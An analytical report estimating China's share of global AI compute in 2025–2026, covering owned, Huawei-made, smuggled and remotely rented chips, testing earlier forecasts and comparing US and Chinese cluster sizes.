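The world's faster growth explains little of the shortfall in the first row. If China had owned 2.16 million H100e, its share of the larger world stock would still have been 10.8%.

The last row is the fairest test because Dean was forecasting use, and on that row his forecast was about right. Chinese developers had 14% of the world's compute. He had forecast 12%, or 13% to 14% in the more detailed part of his forecast.

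The match gets closer with Dean's own definition of an AI chip. He counted a chip only if its Total Processing Performance was at least 4,000, roughly a quarter of an H100's, and it also met a density threshold. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, so it falls outside, along with the chips of nearly all the smaller Chinese makers. Removing them takes about 380,000 H100e off ChinaTalk's total and leaves 2.5 million, or 12% of the world stock. (The calculation applies only the TPP threshold. The density threshold might exclude a few more.)

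This is weak confirmation, because the estimate of rented compute is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. Dean's forecast would be too high if the bottom of that range is correct, and less than half the actual total if the top is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an even wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e for rented compute alone. China's total would be about 12% of the world's compute at the lower bound and more than half at the upper bound.

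ChinaTalk's matching estimate, based on demand, depends heavily on the assumption that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use at any time. ChinaTalk calculated that training and serving Chinese models needs at least 558,000 H100e. If 40% were in use, the estimated fleet would be 1.4 million H100e, or 7% of the world's compute.

### The ownership forecast

Dean's forecast for the four big Chinese companies was too high. A share of 8% to 9% of his 18 million H100e would be 1.4 to 1.6 million at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million through official channels, or 1.3 million including chips from the smaller Chinese makers, and the four companies had only part of that. Smuggled chips could have made up the difference, but Dean expected those to go mainly to other Chinese buyers.

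Dean's figure for the end of 2024 was already too high. It gave the four companies 9% of 8.5 million H100e, or about 770,000. ChinaTalk's count of all legal imports, including H20s sold as late as April 2025, is about 460,000. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and those add about 67,000. Including every chip from the smaller makers through 2025 still leaves the total below 770,000, even though that total covers every buyer in China.

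Dean doesn't show how he arrived at 9%, so the cause of the error isn't certain. One possible cause is the H20's lower computing power. Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s. A million H800s would equal about a million H100e, but a million H20s would equal only 150,000.

### Did the share stay constant?

Dean also claimed that China would keep pace with the rest of the world despite export controls. Testing this properly would require two estimates of China's compute use, made a year apart with the same method, but there is no reliable figure for rented compute even at one date. A rough comparison is possible, though, for chips inside China.

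If the world stock grew 2.5-fold in 2025, it was about 8 million H100e at the end of 2024. The legal imports and Huawei chips counted above come to about 530,000 H100e, or 6.6% of that. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 is 159,000 H100e, another 2%. China's share was therefore around 8.6%, leaving out the smaller Chinese makers. A year later, the share from legal imports and Huawei chips had fallen to 5.6%, but the share from smuggled chips had risen to 3.3%, for a total of 8.9%.

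The inputs are too rough for the difference between 8.6% and 8.9% to be meaningful. But the calculation suggests that the share of chips inside China stayed around 9% through 2025, which is lower than Dean thought but flat, as he predicted.

China's share held steady for roughly the reasons he gave, even though policy changed more than he expected. He thought the four companies would find it slightly harder to buy chips, but the US government cut off H20 sales to China in the month his forecast came out. The US lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, as Epoch AI notes. Huawei's output and smuggling made up for the lost sales.

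### What happened to the 15%

The AI Futures Project's essay relied on a geographic breakdown of supercomputers, so it is best scored by where compute is located. According to Epoch AI's customs-based data, 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China and, by subtraction, 18% is elsewhere. The essay's figures were 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everywhere else.

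The essay's figure was therefore close for the United States but 50% too high for China. The missing compute is in third countries, some of it in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent heavily. ChinaTalk's estimate of all foreign compute that Chinese customers use remotely equals about 5% of the world stock. Adding that to the 10% in China gives 15%, so the essay's figure is about right for the compute China uses, but not for the compute inside the country. The distinction matters because the essay proposed that China could catch up by concentrating nearly all of its compute in one national project, which would be much harder with chips that belong to foreign cloud companies.

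### Was the American advantage tenfold?

Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (May 2025), credits the United States with "roughly 10 times more compute capacity than China". Heim led research on compute at a RAND technology and security center. His figure is an estimate for the time of writing, so it can't be scored as a forecast, but people quote it alongside the AI Futures Project's five-to-one ratio and the two seem to conflict. (Tao also attributes a possible tenfold advantage to RAND, but in high-performance clusters, which is a different measure.)

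Both ratios can be found in the data for the end of 2025, depending on what is counted.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, official channels only | 71% (five largest companies) | 5.6% | 13 to 1 |
| Ownership, with smuggled chips | 71% (five largest companies) | 8.9% | 8 to 1 |
| Location, compute added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Use | At most 86% | 14% | At most 6 to 1 |

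The 71% figure comes from Epoch AI and leaves out smaller American owners such as xAI, so the two ownership ratios are somewhat low. The last row counts all the compute that Chinese developers don't use as American, so it overstates the US share.

Heim wrote about the United States "owning" more chips, so the ten-to-one figure should be compared with the first two rows, and it falls between them. The AI Futures Project's ratio is closest to the last row. Reading Heim's figure as a measure of the compute Chinese developers can use would overstate the American advantage by two-thirds or more.

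Heim's tenfold American lead is hard to reconcile with his estimate that Huawei had obtained about 3 million processor dies from TSMC through a proxy company, enough for roughly 1 million H100e. Chinese companies had also bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia. If all of that had been running in May 2025, a tenfold lead would have meant 14 million H100e in the United States, but Dean put the world total at 10 million that March. Heim's ratio makes sense only if most of the dies were not yet in working chips. That is plausible, since he described the Ascend 910C, which uses them, as still upcoming.

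### What a constant share would now take

Keeping a 12% share gets harder for China as the world stock of AI compute grows. On Dean's numbers, China would need 4.8 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 12 million at the end of 2027. Starting from 2.2 million, it would have to add 2.6 million in 2026 and 7.2 million in 2027. The 2027 addition is more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese developers could use at the end of 2025.

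Huawei can't supply most of the 2.6 million H100e. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, as its predecessor the B200 does, Huawei's output would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, or at most about 15% of the total. The other Chinese makers, legal imports, smugglers and foreign cloud companies would have to provide the remaining 2.2 million or more.

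## How much do legal imports and Chinese-made chips add?

Chinese companies can openly add AI compute by buying the chips that the US government lets Nvidia sell them, or by buying from Huawei and other Chinese makers. These sources will probably add about 1.2 million H100e in 2026, almost all of it Chinese-made. That would nearly double what China had obtained from them by the end of 2025, but it is about 4% of the compute the world is adding this year.

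### Nvidia's legal sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) attributes about a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue to the A800 and H800 in the period before the US government banned them in October 2023. An H800 cost about as much as an H100 and had the same rated speed, so China's share of the computing power Nvidia sold was probably close to its share of revenue.

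That changed with the H20, which Nvidia sold in China from February 2024 to April 2025. It brought in about 13% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue. An H20 cost roughly $12,000, a little under half the price of an H100, but was only 15% as fast. A dollar spent on H20s bought about a third as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s, so that revenue share corresponded to only about 5% of the computing power.

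Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, according to You and colleagues. Another $4.6 billion of sales in spring 2025 would be about 400,000 chips. Together, these 1.4 million chips equal 210,000 H100e, about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's official sales to China from 2022 to 2025.

In July 2025, the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the move was needed to restart China's shipments of critical materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. After Trump's H200 announcement, McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing's own restrictions on H20 imports were "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" and that China was probably holding out for better chips. Beijing restricted the H200 as well in 2026, which counts against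 that explanation.

The January 2026 rule has so far produced few sales. The US government approved H200 purchases by ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. In the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200. Those sales were 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

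At the roughly $25,600 that You and colleagues estimate for an average Hopper chip in 2025, $2.4 billion would buy about 95,000 H200s. That is also about 95,000 H100e, because the H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory. Any H20s among the chips sold would lower the H100e total.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). Nvidia's outlook for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-center compute in China (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

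Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong would cost about $15 billion, so most of them can't be part of that quarter's $2.4 billion. If Beijing let them in, they would add more compute than all of Nvidia's official sales to China from 2022 to 2025.

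### Huawei's output

Huawei's production has grown quickly enough to replace the lost imports. The 2024 and 2025 figures in the table come from You et al., and the 2026 forecast comes from Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

| Year | Ascend chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 450,000 | 180,000 |
| 2025 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

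The 2024 figure is more than twice the 200,000 chips that Epoch AI cited in July 2025. You and colleagues now consider 200,000 an outlier, because three other sources put Huawei's production of its main chip, the 910B, at 400,000 to 450,000. The higher figure raises the estimated share of the world's compute inside China at the end of 2024 from 8.6% to about 10%. China's share would then have slipped to 8.9% during 2025 instead of holding steady as Dean predicted, although the inputs are too rough to be sure of so small a change.

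The correction also makes Dean's starting figure of about 770,000 H100e for China's four big technology companies look less mistaken, because legal imports and Huawei's output now total about 640,000 H100e for all Chinese buyers.

Huawei's revenue forecast fits the growth that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. The table's H100e figures rise by 66%. The number of chips nearly doubles, but total computing power grows less because many of the new chips are slower.

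All these figures use rated speeds. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, is rated at about 77% of an H100's speed, but McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that it achieves about 60% of an H100's performance. If all of Huawei's chips fell short of their ratings by the same proportion, the 880,000 H100e would fall to about 690,000.

### The dies from TSMC

Much of this "Chinese-made" compute uses silicon made in Taiwan. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI.

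Huawei used these dies to make chips already counted in its output, so adding Heim's 1 million H100e for the dies would count the same compute twice. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the chips Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025 contain about 1.9 million dies. Epoch AI assumes that 20% of dies fail during packaging, which raises the number needed to about 2.4 million. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip from those two years, with perhaps 600,000 left over for 2026.

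Huawei probably didn't rely on TSMC for all of them, since SMIC also makes Ascend dies. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. You and colleagues suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, those chips were about a quarter of the total that year.

### Memory

In 2026, memory limits Huawei's output more than dies do. A 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million of these stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of them. Epoch estimates that Huawei had enough left at the start of 2026 for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei had also used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, which left enough for another 150,000.

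CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, so Huawei has designed two versions of its new chip, the Ascend 950. The 950DT uses HBM. The 950PR apparently uses slower memory that CXMT already makes in large volumes, which suits it to the stage of inference that processes a user's prompt.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from. The H100e figures are based on the chips' rated speeds and add up to slightly less than 880,000 because of rounding.

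| Chip | Memory | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. The split is uncertain, particularly for smuggled memory, which Epoch AI infers from unexplained revenue jumps at two Samsung distributors.

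### Why Huawei's percentage falls while its output rises

McGuire forecast Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's. He wanted to show that Huawei would remain far behind even on generous assumptions, so he supposed it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. He assumed Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase production by 50% a year. He then multiplied the number of chips from each company by their Total Processing Performance.

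| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chips as a percentage of Nvidia's | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's computing power as a percentage of Nvidia's | About 5% | About 4% | About 2% |
| Speed of the average Nvidia chip, relative to Huawei's | 3.6 times | 7.4 times | 20 times |

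The last row follows from the two above it. In 2027, Huawei makes 40% as many chips but only 2% as much computing power, so the average Nvidia chip must be about 20 times as fast. (McGuire's rounded percentages make this imprecise, but he also expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by then.)

Huawei's total still grows in this forecast, from about 620,000 H100e in 2025 to 2 million in 2027. Nvidia's grows about eight-fold over the same period, because it makes more than twice as many chips and each is several times as fast. Huawei's average chip gets slower, because an Ascend 950 has about two-thirds of the rated speed of a 910C. This is probably because Huawei chose smaller dies to reduce the share SMIC loses to defects.

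Huawei can't easily make up such a difference by making more chips. Even if it made 80 million Ascend 950s in 2027, a hundred times the number of chips in McGuire's generous case for 2025, they would provide only about 40% of Nvidia's computing power.

McGuire's generous case turned out to be realistic for 2025. It assumed 800,000 chips, which he described as twice the highest public estimate, and You and colleagues think Huawei made that many. His median case was 400,000. However, a quarter of the chips Huawei made were older 910Bs, so their combined computing power was about 530,000 H100e, roughly 14% below his generous case.

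For 2026, Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million chips is halfway between McGuire's median case of 1 million and his generous case of 2 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e, and Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be 3.8% of that. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure is no higher than 6%. McGuire's generous figure was about 4%.

The match between the two percentages is partly a coincidence. Epoch AI expects less from Huawei than McGuire's generous case assumes, but its H100e figures exclude the very fast 4-bit mode of Nvidia's chips, which TPP counts. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as an Ascend 950 at 4 bits, but only about five times at 8 bits.

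### The effect on China's share

A percentage of Nvidia's annual output overstates the share of the world's compute, because Google, Amazon and AMD also supply chips. China also has chipmakers other than Huawei, which Epoch AI assumes accounts for about 80% of the country's domestic AI compute production. If that share holds in 2026, Chinese makers will add about 1.1 million H100e in total. Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October bring the total to 1.2 million.

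China's stock of legally imported and Chinese-made chips would then grow from about 1.3 million to 2.5 million H100e during 2026. If the world's stock reaches 50 million, as Epoch AI's growth rate for chip sales implies, China's share would fall from 6.5% to 5%. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would raise it to about 6%. Beijing's decision on those chips could therefore affect China's share this year more than any plausible error in the estimates of Huawei's output.

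Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is more than twice the highest figure implied by the Institute for Progress, but it covers only a third of the 2.6 million H100e that China would need to gain in 2026 to hold Dean's 12% share. Without the chips in Hong Kong, China would have to get about 1.4 million H100e from smugglers or foreign cloud companies.

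## How much do smuggled chips and compute rented abroad add?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100e into China, and Chinese companies were probably renting about a million more in foreign data centers. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute through official channels. Including smuggled and rented compute raises their share to about 14%, with a range of roughly 10% to 23%.

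### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimated number of chips is smaller, about 466,000, because many of them are faster than an H100.

The estimate combines indictments and news investigations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains with reporting from inside China about restricted chips on sale there. Almost every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so each kind of evidence gives its own estimate of the same total.

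Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e.

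These allegations could overstate what reached China. Most of them have not been through a court, and prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million of the Supermicro servers arrived. But smugglers have probably also moved many chips that nobody noticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60%.)

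Dividing the alleged 282,000 H100e by a detection rate of 25% would give 1.1 million. Epoch AI's median from this evidence is only about 530,000, which implies that its model counts a little under half of the alleged compute, or about 130,000 H100e. From that base, a detection rate of 10% would mean a total of 1.3 million, and a rate of 80% would mean about 160,000. The detection rate is therefore the main uncertainty, and there is little direct evidence about it. Epoch AI chose its median rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

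The evidence from inside China comes from journalists, who have been able to find vendors and ask about their business because reselling restricted chips is legal there. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, roughly the geometric mean of each range, the market would handle 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000. Its full model, run for both years, has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

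This method could count a chip twice if one vendor sells it to another. Still, the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close given how little evidence they share. The combined median is nearer the higher one because averaging two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up.

### Earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling to China in a report for CNAS (2025). They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

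ChinaTalk took that figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025, which first gave a median of 240,000 H100e. After news of the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000.

| Period | Measure | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chips | 136,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 169,000 |
| 2025 | Chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
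| 2024 | H100e | 103,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's totals are about 25% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but about 50% higher in H100e, so much of the disagreement is over which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. The Financial Times found that Blackwell chips were the most sought after and widely available in mid-2025, which favors Epoch AI's assumption.

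The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from Grunewald and Fist's result, and Epoch AI's resale model uses their method and some of their ranges. All three also depend on the same few news investigations.

According to Epoch AI's figures, smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. It may have stopped growing since then, because authorities have disrupted several of the largest operations and the United States now permits some legal sales of better chips, although few of those sales have gone through.

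### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs records provide a partial check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. Smuggling could explain this gap, because smugglers have a reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials but much less reason to hide them from Chinese ones.

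The gap is worth between 140,000 and 210,000 H100e, or between a fifth and a third of the 660,000, at the prices in the three largest cases Epoch AI lists (about $15,000 to $23,000 per H100e). Prices in some of the smaller cases were higher, which would make the gap worth less compute. This compute can't be added to the 660,000 because the same servers may already be among the alleged diversions or in the market that the resale model measures.

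Some or all of the gap could also have causes other than smuggling. If a Malaysian factory ships servers to Hong Kong and a buyer there forwards them to the mainland, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Server imports also include ordinary machines with no AI chips. Epoch AI claims only that the data are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

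Individual cases show that restricted chips have reached China through Malaysia, but not how many have. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center to a unit it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The rack provides about 180 H100e of compute. *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers in October 2026 worth $12.2 million, or about 0.4% of the trade gap.

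### Compute rented abroad

Estimates of rented compute are even less certain, because cloud companies don't publish how much Chinese customers use. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e.

To get the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracts chips sold to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which leaves about 16 million, and then the compute that American frontier laboratories use, which leaves 11 million. Finally, she sorts through the "Other" owners in Epoch AI's data, which leaves about 9 million H100e available to rent.

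The upper bound measures how much cloud capacity has no publicly known user. Many kinds of customers, including American banks and European start-ups, must share that capacity. This calculation uses no evidence about what Chinese companies rent, so the upper bound would be about the same if they rented nothing.

Chinese companies could hardly have rented close to 9 million H100e. That is about five times the roughly 1.74 million that OpenAI, the largest American user of rented AI compute, was using at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI also finds that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. ByteDance and Alibaba have other income, but probably not enough to rent nearly half of the world's AI chips, and rentals on that scale would probably have been noticed.

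The lower bound comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes some of these deals. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models. Chinese customers often reserve capacity there for five to seven years.

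Tencent's 15,000 B200s are equal to about 38,000 H100e. A handful of very large companies could plausibly make the roughly 18 deals of that size needed to reach King's lower bound. Reaching her upper bound would take about 240.

ChinaTalk also starts from reported data centers, and its median estimate is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk also assigns ranges to Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and to data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. Its multiplier for unreported deals is essentially a guess, and could account for much of the difference from King's 670,000.

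Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs, despite the delay in sending data between China and the foreign data center. The chips in a training run must exchange data quickly with one another, but they can do that inside one building in Johor while the engineers sit in Beijing. Carnegie's account of Alibaba and ByteDance suggests that the two companies already train this way. ChinaTalk doubted in April 2026 that such runs were possible because of the delay. But its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published that November, estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, compared with a fifth of its total compute.

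That fifth is lower than the third or more that ChinaTalk estimated in April. ChinaTalk built a new model of China's total compute in the meantime, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese companies are renting less.

### New limits on renting

For most of the period since 2022, US rules restricted where chips could go but not who could use them over the internet. King notes that licenses for H200 sales to China reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 chips, while customers of foreign clouds faced no limit and could rent the faster Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, BIS could have attached conditions about remote users to its export licenses but had not routinely done so. It had fewer powers over data centers inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export.

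BIS changed this with an interim rule on November 16, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply covered chips to a data center abroad if the data center will give companies headquartered in China, or with Chinese parents, access to more than 12 million TPP in total (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about one-fiftieth the size of Tencent's Japanese deal.

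The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered buyers that meet reporting requirements.

It is unclear how much rented compute China will lose. According to ChinaTalk, BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what it will consider. The rule does not currently cover data centers in the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote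 access.

The rule may at least improve the estimates. Data centers abroad must now identify their end users, so company records will contain some of the information that King and ChinaTalk had to guess, though the companies might not publish it.

### Adding the estimates together

The sum starts with the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese companies own through official channels. The low, central and high cases use Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's for rented compute. The last row uses King's upper bound instead.

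| Case | Owned officially | Smuggled | Rented abroad | Total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 million | 0.29 million | 0.6 million | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Central | 1.1 million | 0.66 million | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 14% |
| High | 1.1 million | 1.6 million | 1.8 million | 4.5 million | 23% |
| King's upper bound | 1.1 million | 0 to 1.6 million | 9 million | 10.1 to 11.7 million | 51% to 59% |

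The world total stays at 20 million throughout because it already includes the smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI excludes both from official purchases, so there is no overlap.

Smuggled and rented chips can overlap, though. Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting chips to China, also rents compute in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. If its 50,000 missing chips are in a data center that Nvidia didn't inspect, they belong under rented compute, and the estimate of smuggled compute is too high. King's 9 million could also include chips that are already in China, so the last row gives a range.

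The central total matches the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk calculated, but the components differ. Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 H100e more in smuggled chips than ChinaTalk does, and ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 H100e from the smaller Chinese chipmakers.

Small errors in the world total make little difference to China's estimated share. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) removed about 1 million H100e from its total after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Another correction of that size would raise the central estimate from 14% to just under 15%.

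The low and high cases assume that both estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the likely range narrows to about 11% to 20%. Dean's forecast of 12% is near the low end of that range.

China's compute has kept growing in 2026, but its share of the world total may not have. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million that it rents. The components roughly fit other estimates. Legal imports and Chinese production should reach about 2.5 million by the end of the year, which leaves about 1.1 million for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would reach that level if smugglers matched their 2025 volume. The 4.6 million total is about 9% of a world stock of 50 million.

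### What holds in every case

Even in the low case, Chinese developers can use about 1.8 times as much compute as Chinese companies own through official channels. The 5% figure therefore understates the compute available to them for training.

Most of that compute also comes from American-designed chips. In the low case they make up about 65% of the total, or 59% if smaller Chinese chipmakers are counted, and their share rises with each additional smuggled or rented chip. Huawei may be the largest supplier of the chips Chinese companies buy openly, but it provides less than half of the compute Chinese developers use.

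American companies also still lead in ownership. Even with Epoch AI's highest figure for smuggling, China would own 2.7 million H100e, while the five largest American owners had about 14 million. Renting doesn't affect that ratio, even at King's upper bound, because it doesn't change who owns the chips.

The American lead in use is less secure. If Chinese companies rented 1.8 million H100e, all from those five American owners, those owners would still have more than 12 million left for themselves and their other customers, nearly three times China's 4.5 million in the high case. Only King's upper bound would erase that lead, and it is not based on any evidence of Chinese use.

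## Did the gap in the largest clusters widen as forecast?

The gap widened in absolute terms but changed little as a ratio. In June 2025 the largest known American cluster had about 280,000 H100e more than the largest known Chinese one, and by August 2026 the difference was about a million. The ratio went from about 16 to 1 to about 14 to 1. These figures compare clusters located in each country. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, and one Malaysian site they may be using is more than three times the size of any known cluster in China.

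### Why the largest cluster matters

The chips in a training run must exchange data quickly, so developers usually keep a run in one cluster, and the size of the cluster limits the size of the run. China's largest known cluster is Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, with about 81,000 H100e. At 40% utilization, it could do about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100e and could do 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP under the same assumptions.

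Developers can exceed the limit by splitting a run between sites. Google reportedly did so for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese test network that links 40 cities. The project claims the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center, but training a frontier model would be a much harder test.

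Developers also haven't needed all of the largest clusters for one training run. Pilz and colleagues find that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If that is still true, a Chinese company could match the largest American run with a cluster a tenth the size of Colossus 2. Horinger, at about a fourteenth, would be slightly too small.

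### How fast the largest clusters grow

The computing speed of the world's leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Operators used 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Power use doubled each year, and hardware costs grew 1.9-fold. The paper projects these trends forward from the first Colossus, which had the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips in March 2025.

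| June of | H100e | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| 2029 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The 2030 cluster would equal the whole world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025.

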